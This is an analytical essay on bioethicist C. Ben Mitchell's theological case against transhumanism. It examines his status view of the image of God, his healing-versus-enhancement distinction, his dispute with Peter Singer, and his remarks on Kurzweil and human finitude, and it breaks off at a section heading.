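# C. Ben Mitchell's theological objections to transhumanism

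## Mitchell's work and his account of the image of God

C. Ben Mitchell is an American moral philosopher and bioethicist who has spent most of his career explaining medical ethics to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Since the early 2000s he has also argued against transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and finite intelligence. The Genesis teaching that God made human beings in his own image (*imago Dei*) is the basis for both his defence of weak and dependent people and much of his case against redesigning the species.

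### Career and main texts

Mitchell was the pastor of a small church in Mississippi before he took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Tennessee, which included a year of clinical residency in hospitals. According to Baptist Press, the Southern Baptist news service, he calls himself a "translator" who explains human genetics to pastors and tells scientists what Southern Baptists worry about. He worked for the agency that is now the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the denomination's public-policy arm, and went on advising it for years. In a report on his testimony to Congress against human cloning, Baptist Press identifies him as the ERLC's consultant on biomedical issues.

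Mitchell taught at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary from 1997 to 1999, then for a decade at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School near Chicago, part of Trinity International University. From 2006 to 2008 he directed the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, an evangelical research centre that formally joined Trinity in 2007. He moved to Union University in Tennessee in 2009 as professor of moral philosophy, and retired from full-time work in July 2020, partly to care for his father. Union University describes him as semi-retired and lists him as a fellow of the ERLC and an affiliate professor at Trinity. Education News Canada's *Trinity Western University Welcomes Trinity Evangelical Divinity School* reports that the divinity school moved to the Canadian university in January 2026. Trinity International University's *Bioethics Center to Join LeTourneau University* (2025) announced that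 the Center would move to Texas the same month.

For nearly all of this time he edited *Ethics & Medicine*, a journal of Christian medical ethics. *Human Cloning* (Mitchell, 1998) already lists him as its editor, and he stepped down in 2020. His successor, Michael Sleasman, credits him in *A New Chapter for Ethics & Medicine Revisited* (2021) with speeding up the journal's turn towards emerging technologies and "human futures".

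His main texts on the subject, in order, are these:

- In 2004 Agnieszka Tennant, in *Define ‘Better’*, interviewed him for the magazine *Christianity Today* about nanotechnology and attempts to improve the species.
- *Biotechnology and the Human Good* (2007), which he wrote with John Kilner, Edmund Pellegrino, Jean Bethke Elshtain and Scott Rae, offers a Christian framework for judging biotechnology.
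- A joint interview with Kilner about that book, which the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (2008) republished, covers personhood, machines and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.
- A 2009 essay deals with human enhancement.
- Mitchell (2013), in *The Audacity of the Imago Dei*, treats the legacy and "uncertain future" of human dignity.
- *Christian Bioethics* (2014), a dialogue with the physician D. Joy Riley, argues at length with the World Transhumanist Association, as Cochran (2015), in *Review of Christian Bioethics*, reports.
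- Lectures from 2017 take up technology and human limits.
- Mitchell (2022), in *The Frailties of Embodied Existence*, charges transhumanism with contempt for the body.

### Transhuman, posthuman, uploaded, excarnate

In a statement quoted on the blog of the Evangelical Free Church of America (EFCA), transhumanists say that people already improve themselves through education and culture, and can also use technology to "move beyond what some would think of as 'human.'" A being that did so would be posthuman, meaning so altered, or so differently made, that it no longer counted as human. Mitchell takes the prefix "trans" to refer to a transition and the posthuman to be the movement's goal. He grants that many people who have never heard of transhumanism want sharper minds and longer lives, but he does not think they share that goal.

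Mind uploading is a proposal to copy or transfer a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Victoria Lorrimar, in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, counts it among the more radical transhumanist proposals because it would replace a frail body with existence as software. Mitchell calls this kind of ambition excarnation, which means leaving the body or devaluing it. It is the opposite of the incarnation, in which Christians believe God took on human flesh in Jesus. Other Christians use the word for more ordinary behavior. Joel Oesch begins *Embodied Living in the Age of Excarnation* with a tourist in Melbourne who walked off a pier while reading Facebook. The term overstates what uploading could achieve, because a mind on a computer would still depend on physical hardware. *From San Junipero to Eternity?* instead calls such a mind "otherwise-embodied".

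### Abilities, relationships or a given status

Genesis does not explain what the image of God consists of. An old and influential view is that people resemble God in their abilities to reason, choose and know themselves, which other animals lack or have to a lesser degree. Other theologians locate the image in relationships, so that human beings image God through communion with him and with each other. *Prospects for Human Dignity after Darwin*, a chapter on the history of the idea, finds strands of both views in the older Western notion of dignity, which joined rational function to a special bond with the divine.

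Mitchell holds that the image of God is a status. On his view, a human being holds it as an officer holds a rank, even while asleep or ill, except that nobody earns it and no human authority can take it away. The Latin *dignitas*, as James Mumford explains, meant the honour due to someone's rank or office, and Christianity gave that honour to every human being.

When Tennant asked him in 2004 what it means to be human, Mitchell answered that it is "to be an imager of God", and that the phrase is not "shorthand for capacities that humans possess, like reason, will, or awareness". He called the image "ontological", meaning that it belongs to what human beings are, regardless of what they can do. In 2022 he still described it as independent of ability or disability, calling it a status "vested by God", and added that those who bear it are necessarily embodied.

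This reading is attractive because it leaves nobody out. Abilities come in degrees, develop late in childhood and are often lost before death. If human worth rests on them, it should rise and fall with them. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Christian Explorations in the Concept of Human Dignity* states that dignity belongs to everyone only if its source does not come in degrees. Basing worth on relationships that need two participants has a similar weakness, since a man with advanced dementia may recognise neither his wife nor his God. One can reply that God maintains the relationship regardless, but a relationship that holds whatever the person does is hard to distinguish from a status.

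Mitchell's 2013 chapter appeared in *Imago Dei*, a short book in which an Orthodox, a Catholic and a Protestant scholar each gave an account of human dignity. According to a notice of the book in First Things, the Orthodox theologian John Behr looked to humanity's destiny ("we have yet to become human") and the Catholic Russell Hittinger to its social life, while Mitchell took a biblical approach and grounded the image in an account of what human beings are. Behr's language of an unfinished humanity sounds closer to transhumanism than Mitchell's view that the image is already complete in an embryo, although Behr expects God to do the finishing.

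This makes the image hard to use against transhumanism, because if no loss of ability can remove it, it is unclear how a gain in ability could. When Tennant asked when we might be in danger of losing our humanity, Mitchell answered that human beings remain human "from conception through eternity" and that he did not know how, or whether, anyone could alter the image. If scientists removed a brain and kept the body alive, he said, they would have violated the human without necessarily destroying it. So a person with a neural implant or edited genes presumably still bears the image. The status view rules out treating anyone as less than human, but Mitchell needs further premises about healing, limits and the body to show that people should not try to enhance themselves.

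### The dispute with Peter Singer

The status view is most clearly useful as a reply to Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer denies that belonging to the human species matters morally in itself. Reasons to Believe's *Singer's Zinger* quotes him as calling it "medieval" to hold that human life is sacred merely because it is human. He bases a life's moral standing on attributes such as self-awareness, and Christianity Today describes the result as a sliding scale on which unborn children and adults with dementia do not have full status.

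In the 2008 interview that the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity republished, Mitchell traced the disagreement to a distinction between human beings and "persons". He said that Singer and his colleagues count as a person any being with conscious awareness, by which he meant reason, will and experience, so apes qualify and unborn humans do not. Mitchell accepts that a person need not be human, since he counts the Father, the Son, the Holy Spirit, angels and demons as persons, but he holds that every human being is a person.

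Mitchell's summary of Singer is compressed. Singer holds that a creature's pain counts whether or not it is a person, and that personhood mainly affects how wrong it is to kill it. But Mitchell correctly identifies where they disagree. If worth depends on rational ability, a woman with end-stage Alzheimer's disease has less worth than she once had, and a foetus has none yet. Mitchell finds that conclusion intolerable and rejects the premise, while Singer keeps the premise and accepts much of the conclusion, so neither can persuade the other just by repeating the case.

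*Human Dignity and Biomedicine* (2012), an unsigned editorial from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, first ran in *Ethics & Medicine* while Mitchell edited the journal. It argues that most people would agree that raping someone with a severe intellectual disability violates that person's dignity, whether or not the victim can make rational choices. It suggests that this could be so only if dignity rests on membership of the human species. But one can also condemn the rape without mentioning species, because the victim can suffer and has a body and a life that others may not use. A patient in a persistent vegetative state, who probably feels nothing, is a harder case for Singer's side, and people's intuitions about such patients differ.

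The editorial also borrows a view from the philosophers Patrick Lee and Robert George, who hold that any being whose *nature* includes the capacity for thought and free choice has full moral worth, even if the individual never develops that capacity. This protects the foetus and the dementia patient just as well as Mitchell's account does. But it still makes worth depend on the abilities that belong to a being's kind, and it would extend to any other kind of creature with a rational nature. On Mitchell's account, only human beings have the image of God, because God gave it only to them.

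Mitchell added a further argument in 2008. He said that if personhood depends on a list of abilities, sophisticated computers, artificial intelligences and robots would qualify "as long as someone ascribes to them rational capacity", a will and conscious experience. But on an ability-based account, a machine would have to actually have conscious experience, and nobody could make it a person by saying so. A follower of Singer can therefore accept the inference and hold that if a machine really were conscious, its interests ought to count. The argument works as a warning only for people who already believe that a machine could never be a person. Mitchell's view that angels are persons makes that belief harder to defend, because he cannot say that all persons are human. He can still say that no machine bears the image of God. In 2019 he was among more than sixty evangelicals who signed a statement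 on artificial intelligence. They denied that AI will ever attain "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers", as quoted in ERLC's *What just happened?*.

Other philosophers besides Singer doubt the appeal to species. Matthew C. Jordan observes that a defender of the sanctity of life must show that mere membership in *Homo sapiens* is enough for special moral status, which is "not an easy task". Alasdair Cochrane, in a passage that First Things' *Denying Intrinsic Human Dignity in Bioethics* quotes to rebut, calls it arbitrary to stipulate that all humans and only humans have dignity. Critics of "speciesism" go further and compare the preference for one's own species to a preference for one's own race. Mitchell has an answer to the charge of arbitrariness, which is that humans have this status because God conferred it, but the answer depends on that belief being true.

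### Persuading people who do not share the faith

Mitchell faces the objection that if people know about the image of God only because God revealed it, an argument from the image cannot persuade anyone who does not accept the revelation. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a version of this objection in 2008 against the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. In his New Republic article *The Stupidity of Dignity*, Pinker called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion". Mitchell took him to mean that people use talk of dignity to smuggle religion into public debate.

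First Things' *Bioethicist C. Ben Mitchell “Gets” the Importance of Human Exceptionalism* excerpts a book review in which Mitchell wrote, "Let's not sneak anything in, let's be quite honest about it," and conceded that human dignity owes its origin to revelation and not to science. He added that one need not be a Jew or a Christian to believe in it, and pointed to what he thinks the belief has produced, including hospitals, the abolition of slavery and international human rights. This argument from results may give an unbeliever a reason to want the doctrine to be widely held, but that is different from a reason to think it true. Wesley Smith, whose book Mitchell was reviewing, welcomed the review but insisted that the case for human exceptionalism needs no religion.

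Elsewhere Mitchell's side argues in both religious and secular terms. Kilner said that *Biotechnology and the Human Good* makes its case in biblical terms for the church and in philosophical terms for the world at large, and that its chapter on dignity starts from a concern religious and non-religious people already share. The editorial in *Ethics & Medicine* also appeals to common ground. It treats dignity as a first principle that needs no proof, and claims an "overlapping consensus" among atheists, Muslims, Christians and Buddhists. Crossway's *Human Dignity*, a piece from the publisher of Mitchell's *Ethics and Moral Reasoning*, repeats much of the editorial almost word for word but adds a final step the editorial leaves out, naming Christ, the image of the invisible God, as the real ground of human dignity.

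Gilbert Meilaender, the Lutheran theologian who wrote the afterword to *Imago Dei*, doubted that explaining the image of God was the best way to settle public disputes over dignity. But he thought citizens owe one another an honest account of what motivates them. According to First Things, he suspected that plain biblical language might reach people better than philosophical substitutes.

In *A Bioethicist Looks Toward the Future of Human Dignity*, Mitchell retells the story of Jacques Maritain, the Catholic philosopher associated with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, who said that its supporters agreed about the rights "on condition no one asks us why". Mitchell concludes that Christians should happily use the common language of dignity and still confess where dignity comes from. But this kind of agreement holds only in easy cases such as torture and slavery. It fails on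 embryos because the parties disagree about who belongs to the human family. When biologists proposed to stop calling one laboratory technique cloning, Mitchell told The Pathway (2006) that an embryo made that way is "a cloned human being". Someone who holds that dignity begins with consciousness can endorse every article of the 1948 declaration and still reject that claim. The same person can also want to enhance the species, since believing that all existing humans have equal worth does not settle whether they may change what their descendants will be.

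## Healing and enhancement: the 2004 interview and the 2009 essay

Mitchell's argument against changing human bodies relies on a distinction between therapy, which restores a person to normal functioning, and enhancement, which raises functioning above normal. He used the distinction in the 2004 interview about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and defined it more carefully in a short 2009 essay. He drew on the Bible in the interview but hardly mentions religion in the essay, so his argument there depends much more on the distinction.

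### Cautions without a ban

When Tennant asked whether the Bible prohibits enhancement, Mitchell said he knew of no specific prohibition but found "a number of cautions". The main one was the tower of Babel, the story in Genesis in which people start building a tower to the heavens and God scatters them. Mitchell reads it as a warning against usurping God's authority. He also thinks the Bible obliges Christians to care for "the least of these", the poor, sick or suffering, but finds no matching duty to advance the species.

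Babel alone is weak evidence, since the builders were not altering their bodies and a warning about ambition could apply just as well to space flight. Mitchell connects it to enhancement by asking who is fit to define a better human being, a judgment that he thinks would take "a godlike omniscience". He said that sharper eyesight or a quicker mind would make people different, but he doubted that it would make them a better species. Improving one ability might also weaken another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot into errors. But nobody needs omniscience to judge that a particular change would probably help a particular person, and doctors make such judgments every day. Mitchell's question is therefore a much more serious problem for plans to improve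 the whole species than for a woman who wants a better memory.

Tennant then suggested that Christians might not aspire to enhance themselves at all if they see God in Christ, who gave up equality with God to take on weak human flesh. "That's exactly right," Mitchell answered, and he added Paul's teaching that we are strong when we are weak. Taken alone, this argument would also count against healing, because sick people are weak too, and Mitchell wants doctors to heal them. He separates healing from enhancement by appealing to creation. For him, healing means "restoring the original good God created", as Jesus did, and people may use technology to bring creation back towards that good.

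He gave a more everyday account when Tennant mentioned the cognitive scientist Andy Clark, who claims that anyone with a pacemaker or a pen is already a cyborg. Mitchell replied that glasses do not enhance anyone, because they restore sight. He wanted "healing" to mean restoring lost capacities, and "enhancement" to mean improving the species or taking someone beyond its "statistical norm". He said that builders set kitchen cabinets at a height that suits most people, then lower them for someone with a gene for short stature.

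These accounts of healing are hard to reconcile. A man born with poor eyesight sees worse than average but has not lost any sight. In a world Christians call fallen, the average person grows stiff and forgetful and then dies, so the average is a poor guide to the good that God originally made.

### Lovy and the repair of the world

Howard Lovy, a journalist, replied to the interview within weeks. He writes in *Nanotech and Judaism* that he had been managing editor of the Jewish Telegraphic Agency before he helped found a nanotechnology magazine, and that he started his blog, NanoBot, to discuss ethical questions the magazine would not cover. In NanoBot's *Nanotech and Tikkun* (2004), he quoted Mitchell on Babel and "the least of these", then offered an idea from his own tradition, *tikkun olam*, Hebrew for "repairing the world". In his version, which comes from the Jewish mystical tradition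 of Kabbalah, creation has shattered from a pristine state and only human action can put the pieces back in order.

Lovy did not say that enhancement counts as repair, and he admitted that people stretch the concept to fit their own causes. Still, his reply bears on the weakest point in Mitchell's account. Both men see good technology as restoring an original state that no living person has seen. If that state was better than today's average, repair could take people well above the average. Mitchell would presumably answer that God, not human skill, completes the restoration. But that answer only addresses who may do the work, and a doctor could not use it to decide where to stop.

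### The soldier and the next generation

Mitchell also worried that society would treat people who could not get enhancements, or did not want them, as second-class citizens. Tennant objected that some people already drive expensive cars while others labour in sweatshops. Mitchell replied that such injustices are terrible but do not alter the species. With gene editing, people could for the first time change themselves in ways their children would inherit, and a mistake would harm the next generation.

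This is the best argument in the interview, and it depends on no religious premise. It also has little to do with the line between therapy and enhancement, because a heritable edit meant to remove a disease could go wrong and pass to descendants in the same way, while a memory drug that wears off by evening passes nothing on.

Mitchell's answer about soldiers follows the same logic. Tennant asked whether he would recommend nanotechnology that gave soldiers the best possible chance of survival. Mitchell first recalled Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam to protect their own troops, many of whom later suffered from the contamination. He then said he would find an enhancement acceptable if the soldier volunteered, understood the consequences, could have the change reversed and could not pass it on to children.

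So in 2004 Mitchell did not hold that exceeding the human norm is wrong in itself. His conditions also do not apply only to soldiers. A surgeon who takes a drug to stay alert through a long night of operations may meet all of them, and so may a student. Perhaps Mitchell thought that mortal danger justified the enhancement, since Tennant had asked about survival, but he did not make danger a condition. He also did not discuss how freely a soldier can volunteer when a commanding officer makes the suggestion.

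Mitchell advised lawmakers to deal with poverty and disease first, because he considered talk of enhancement "a luxury" as long as health care is unjust. He also suggested that churches might become "the new techno Amish", who ask how each technology would change the way they live rather than rejecting all of them.

### The 2009 essay

Mitchell published *On Human Bioenhancements* in *Ethics & Medicine*, the journal he edited, and CBHD (2010), the bioethics centre he had once directed, republished it. His position is firmer here: "We should resist human bioenhancement technologies". He defines these as technologies that "magnify human biological function beyond species typical norms", whether they work through genes, drugs, prostheses or reproduction. Therapies, such as kidney dialysis, LASIK (laser eye surgery) and angioplasty (widening a blocked artery), restore function to those norms.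 Adding twenty IQ points to someone with a normal IQ is an enhancement.

Mitchell gives three reasons for resisting enhancement: it conflicts with the goals of medicine, violates justice, and makes society complicit in harmful stereotypes. None of these is theological, and the essay doesn't mention the image of God, Babel or Paul. It comes closest to scripture when it offers the Hebrew word *shalom* as another name for health, and when it closes with a line about the sick needing a physician, which echoes a saying of Jesus. Mitchell had been working with feminists and environmentalists against the misuse of nanotechnology, so he had practice in arguing from shared premises. But by arguing this way, he can no longer appeal to creation to explain why the species-typical norm should matter.

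Mitchell's main illustration is a conversation with a fertility specialist. The doctor used preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the testing of embryos before transfer to the womb, to help couples have children free of inherited disease. Two orchestral musicians asked him for a child with perfect pitch. He refused, and told Mitchell that he could not say exactly why, but his intuition was that it was unethical.

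Selecting an embryo for perfect pitch fits Mitchell's definition oddly. Choosing one embryo over another does not improve anyone's hearing, and the child would have inherited the trait from her parents in the usual way. Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, points out that writers do not always count reproductive selection as enhancement, because it determines which person will exist and does not alter anyone. By the same reasoning, screening out a disease does not heal anyone. The doctor was really distinguishing medical from non-medical reasons for choosing an embryo. *Extending preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, makes the acceptability of screening for perfect pitch depend on the parents' needs and on any harm to embryos, children and society. Mitchell believes that every embryo bears the image of God, yet his essay does not mention the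 embryos that such a clinic leaves unused.

### Glasses, vaccines and twenty IQ points

Glasses and LASIK bring poor sight up to the ordinary level, so both count as therapy under Mitchell's rule. A surgeon who used the same laser to sharpen an archer's normal eyes would be enhancing her. The distinction depends on how a technology is used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why regulators cannot simply pick out "enhancement technologies" and restrict them, because nearly all of them will have some medical use.

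Vaccination is harder to classify as healing or enhancement, because a vaccine gives a healthy child a resistance to disease that she would otherwise lack, which can be described as enhancing her immune system. Douglas considers excluding prevention from the definition of enhancement, but concedes that this would be ad hoc. *Ethical Issues in Enhancement* describes a scheme in which inoculating a child is proper medicine but not therapy. Mitchell's position is similar, since he calls the goals of medicine "restorative and preventive" but defines therapy by restoration alone. He could say that a vaccine only prompts the body to do what it normally does after an infection. That seems fair for vaccines, but it would not cover a case that Roberts (2014), in *Treating the Enhancement Debate*, adapts from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. People who live near Chernobyl or Fukushima face radiation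 that a normal body cannot withstand for long. A treatment that made their tissues more resistant would take them beyond the species norm to keep them healthy.

Mitchell's own example of enhancement is someone whose IQ rises twenty points, from 100 to 120. Test designers set the average at 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If someone has always scored 75, whether the same gain is therapy or enhancement depends on what "normal" means. If it means average, raising her score to 95 is therapy. But if the normal range begins at 70, two standard deviations below the average, she was already normal, and the treatment is an enhancement, even though it leaves her less able than most people. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, argue that a cut-off of this kind is arbitrary and has no real medical or moral significance.

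It matters a good deal which side of the line she falls on. Dunlop and Savulescu (2015), in *Distributive justice and cognitive enhancement in lower, normal intelligence*, call an IQ of 75 the most important threshold in modern life. They report that most cognitive enhancement drugs help people more the further below average they are, and they argue on egalitarian grounds for enhancing people of low but normal intelligence. These people are surely among those Mitchell meant by "the least of these". If his definition classes helping them as enhancement rather than healing, his biblical principle is the better guide.

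Douglas describes two people who both have an IQ of 100, one of whom had an IQ of 150 before a head injury. Raising the injured person's score is healing under Mitchell's 2004 wording, which refers to lost capacities. Under the 2009 wording, raising either person's score is enhancement because both are already at the norm. Few people would accept that verdict about the injured person. Mitchell could repair the definition by measuring patients against their own earlier level, but then the same treatment would be classified differently for two people with the same abilities because of their histories. Douglas finds that difference ethically irrelevant. This slightly overstates the point, because the injured person may have built a career on the abilities she lost. But her loss gives doctors a reason to treat her first, and does not make it wrong to help the other person.

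### Ageing and a norm that moves

Bostrom and Roache ask about an 80-year-old man who regains the stamina, eyesight and reaction time he had in his twenties. They find it equally natural to call this therapy or enhancement. Mitchell's answer depends on whom the doctor compares the patient with, because the patient is now far above the norm for men of 80 but roughly at the norm for healthy adults.

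Mitchell's own examples fit the second comparison better. He counts reading glasses as restoration, but almost everyone needs them by late middle age, so they would be an enhancement if the standard were what is typical at 60. If doctors may restore a 60-year-old's eyes to an earlier standard, though, the definition gives no reason not to do the same for her heart, her liver and eventually the ageing process itself. Mitchell's objections to seeking a much longer life come from his view of death and human limits, not from this definition.

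The norm can also move. Roberts observes that if therapy means raising people to the average, each success raises the average and so justifies more therapy. Suppose doctors raised everyone with an IQ below 100 to exactly 100 and left everyone else alone. On the usual bell curve, the new average would be about 106, and the treated half of the population would be six points below it. If most people later took a drug that raised their IQ by twenty points, someone still at 100 would be well below normal, and the treatment Mitchell resisted would count as therapy for that person.

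Mitchell could avoid the endless climb by treating the norm as a range and ending therapy once a patient reaches the floor of that range. The floor would still rise as the population changed unless he fixed it at some date. He would then need to explain why the people of, say, 2009 should set the standard for everyone after them. A believer in creation has at least the beginning of an answer, but Mitchell does not give one in the essay.

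### Is a blurred line enough?

Mitchell knew that people on both sides consider the line between healing and enhancement "vanishingly thin". He replied, correctly, that the lack of a bright line "does not mean no line can be drawn". Sloane (2024), in *Enhancing Medicine*, compares the distinction to the one between dogs and wolves, which people draw from clear examples without an exact criterion. Even Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), who defend enhancement, say in *Human Enhancement Ethics* that the line "need not be sharp". They ask for a line that is not arbitrary and that corresponds to something morally important.

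The story of the fertility doctor does not meet that demand. It shows that an experienced doctor could classify a case by intuition, but he could not say what made the request wrong. Norman Daniels's criticism is more damaging, because he helped develop the idea of using species-typical functioning to decide which medical interventions have priority. Daniels (2008), in *Negative and Positive Genetic Interventions*, holds that the distinction is at best an imperfect guide to the health care that society owes people, and that it cannot mark the boundary between permissible and impermissible genetic interventions. An insurer might reasonably use it to decide what to cover, but it does not follow that patients do wrong when they pay for the rest themselves.

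In 2022 Mitchell called the distinction between healing and enhancement "a now notoriously vexed distinction". The remark was an aside, and he did not withdraw the 2009 essay, but he no longer made the distinction the centre of his case. Douglas describes a more modest use for it, in which the label "enhancement" can serve as a "red flag", a sign that an intervention needs a closer look. That use fits the cautions and the soldier exception of 2004 rather well, but a general call for resistance needs the three arguments to succeed.

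### Medicine, fairness and stereotypes

Mitchell first argues that medicine exists for the patient's good, which he takes to mean keeping people well or restoring as much normal function as possible. He traces this aim to the Hippocratic Oath and fears that consumer demand is turning doctors into "body plumbers" who supply whatever the customer wants. Bostrom and Roache reply that ordinary medicine already includes contraception, obstetrics, palliative care and plastic surgery, none of which mainly cures disease or injury.

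Sloane, writing as a Christian, agrees that restoration is too narrow an account and offers a better one. He sees medicine as a community's care for people when illness, injury or disability has exposed their vulnerability. This account includes hospice care but still leaves enhancement outside the doctor's job. Sloane deliberately leaves open whether enhancement is wrong, and he discusses Jérôme Goffette's proposal to treat it as a separate profession with clients instead of patients. The argument from medicine's goals can therefore give doctors grounds to refuse enhancement without showing that a healthy adult should not go to a technician for it. The argument also fits badly with Mitchell's own soldier, whom somebody would have to enhance.

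Writing soon after the Beijing Olympics, Mitchell argued from justice by comparing enhanced intelligence or musical ability to doping, on the grounds that both give unfair advantages over rivals. Yet doping is cheating largely because the rules forbid it, and officials can change the rules or share out the advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the International Olympic Committee provided all teams with a new type of swimsuit at the Sydney games, and unequal access to enhancements is likewise a reason to widen access. Life is also less competitive than a race. A drug benefits a runner only by helping her beat other runners, whereas Buchanan, as Douglas reports, expects more capable workers to benefit everyone through lower prices and faster science.

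Mitchell also argues, on grounds of justice, that rich Westerners should not buy enhancements while much of the world lacks basic care. This argument is harder to answer, because wider access would take a long time and people need care now. It seems right as a ranking of priorities, but it also counts against expensive therapy, including LASIK for people who could manage with glasses, so it is not specific to enhancement. The two-class society he feared in 2004 is a stronger worry when the advantages are heritable, because the first families to buy them could pass on their lead before anyone else gained access.

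His third argument, which comes from the philosopher Margaret Little, is that a culture that legitimises procedures motivated by prejudice becomes complicit in that prejudice. Some Asian girls, for example, have surgery to make their eyes rounder, and Mitchell blames the Barbie-doll ideal for American teenagers' distress about their bodies. The argument is persuasive about cosmetic surgery, but it has much less force against a better memory or stronger resistance to infection, which people would have reason to want even in a society without prejudice.

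Mitchell adds that enhancement would undercut the effort to teach equal respect for people with disabilities. Some disability scholars, however, make the same complaint about the standard he relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites their wariness of medicine's "fatal attraction to normalizing" and raises the question of whether engineers should design powered wheelchairs to stop at the distance where a walker would tire, to avoid enhancing the user. Nobody thinks they should, and Mitchell's kitchen cabinet example suggests that he would agree, because he changed the room to suit the person instead of changing her height.

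## Kurzweil, long life and human limits: the 2008 interview and the 2017 lectures

When Mitchell discussed ageing, Ray Kurzweil and digital life, he relied less on the species-typical norm than on finitude, the idea that human beings are creatures with limits and should not resent those limits.

### The quest for immortality

Mitchell was working on the subject by July 2001. *The Quest for Immortality* (Mitchell, 2001), his plenary address to a conference on ageing and death, discussed the moral and social implications of life extension and how Christians should respond. *Aging, Death, and the Quest for Immortality* (Mitchell, Orr and Salladay, 2004), the book that grew from the conference, included a chapter by Mitchell with the same title as his address. Most of the other chapters deal with old age as it is now, including dementia, rationing and palliative care. The publisher's description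 of the book criticises a society that "increasingly loathes every facet of aging" (Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, 2004). In 2017 Mitchell made loathing central to his diagnosis of transhumanism.

Mitchell asked an audience in Dallas to imagine promising to stay married "til death do us part" when death might be 450 years away, according to the Southern Baptist Texan's *BIOETHICS*. The example shows that very long lives would change marriage, but a couple might welcome the change. *Trying to Live Forever?* (Just 2020), a survey of Christian views on life extension, distinguishes cautionary objections, which a good enough solution would remove, from prohibitive ones, which no solution could meet. Mitchell's example raises a cautionary objection. A prohibitive objection would have to show that such a long life is wrong for human beings, however well they arranged it.

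### Kurzweil and Warwick

In the 2008 interview that the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity republished, Mitchell saw both hope and danger in biotechnology and did not reject it outright. Asked what it might bring, he began with gene therapy, sight for the blind, restored limbs and a lifespan longer by "a significant number of years". "All things being equal, these are hopeful advances," he said. He then added that all things are not equal, and gave two examples of darker possibilities.

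His first example was Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. Mitchell said that Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge by 2045 and a new species to evolve. He explained the "singularity" as the point at which computers become at least as smart as the human brain. This account conflates two forecasts. ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from an Australian Christian organisation, takes the dates for both from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that an expert judge who conversed with it for hours would be unable to tell it from a person, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. According to Morgan's *The Singularity Is a Mirror* (2025), Kurzweil expects that by then machines will be far more intelligent than humans and people will have joined their minds to the machines.

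Morgan thinks the merger is impossible because computers process information without understanding it, but he accepts that AI already rivals or surpasses people in many areas. AI has advanced considerably since he wrote, and the 2029 date now looks like a conservative estimate, if anything. The merger has much further to go, since brain implants still do little more than let some patients control a device by thought.

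Mitchell's talk of a "new species" is also disputable. Julian Huxley, the biologist who named transhumanism, described it in 1950 as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" (quoted by ISCAST). In the interview, Mitchell did not argue that the merged beings would no longer be human or explain why merging would be wrong. His general case implies that Kurzweil's goal rejects the limits of being a creature, but he did not make that argument against Kurzweil by name.

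His second example was Kevin Warwick, a robotics professor at Reading University who had put computer chips in his arm and wrist and wanted one in his brain. Warwick had said that human potential is "pretty limited" if people keep their present physical form. Surgeons already implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, so a brain chip is not alarming in itself. Warwick differs from those patients because he wanted one to overcome human limits.

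Mitchell also warned that churches would accept any technology that promised longer life, and that "we are slowly losing our humanity". He holds that nobody can lose the status of being human, so he seems to have meant that people are losing a human way of living. He admitted to "living a very inhuman lifestyle" himself. On that reading, the danger comes from habits and could affect even a person with no implants.

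### The Norton Lectures

Mitchell developed this concern in his March 2017 Norton Lectures at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, titled "Homo Sapiens to Homo Deus: Technology as Mastery or Master?" *Homo Deus* ("man the god") is a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who predicts that the main products of this century will be bodies, brains and minds. Mitchell (2016), in *Christians & Digital Media*, had quoted Harari at length and discussed many of the same topics as the lectures.

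The first lecture was titled "Human Beings as Technology Makers", according to Southern Seminary's *Norton Lectures*. Southern Seminary (2017) reported that Mitchell based his concerns on the creation story in Genesis, where he finds human beings to be "knowers with set limits" and "technologists for survival and subsistence". The phrase about subsistence is narrower than his essay of the year before, where he said that God shares creativity with human beings, that "create we must", and that people rightly improve and steward resources "including our own bodies". Genesis fits the essay better, since it names Jubal as the father of those who play the harp and flute, which people don't need to survive.

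Mitchell then argued that technology is never free of values. When the United States built its interstate highways, he said, Americans had to value owning and maintaining a car. The example shows how a choice can stop being optional, because once shops and jobs have moved out along the highway, a family that would rather not drive struggles to reach them. This strengthens the fear Mitchell voiced in 2004 about people who decline enhancement. A promise that nobody will be forced to take a memory drug is little reassurance if schools and employers come to assume that everyone has taken it. But the example does not show that highways were a mistake, and a decision to refuse a technology expresses values too.

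Mitchell then said that "the lament of limitation", a kind of self-loathing, drives people to perfect the human condition. He argued that transhumanists and some roboticists hope for a "techno-utopia" in which the enhanced life no longer looks very human. He told the students, "Do not loathe your incarnation," and warned them not to exchange it for "a new Gnosticism".

The ancient Gnostics generally held that the material world was a botched or evil creation and that secret knowledge could free the spirit from it. Catholic theologians have since made a similar charge. Catholic World Report's *Incarnate Transcendence in an Age of Transhumanist Counterfeits* (2026) describes a document by the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican. The commission sees "neo-Gnosticism" in the wish to free the self from all dependence and limitation, cut off from body and community. The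 label fits people who want to exist as software, but it fits a researcher who wants to keep his body for a thousand years much less well, because he hopes to stay in the material world.

### What self-loathing would prove

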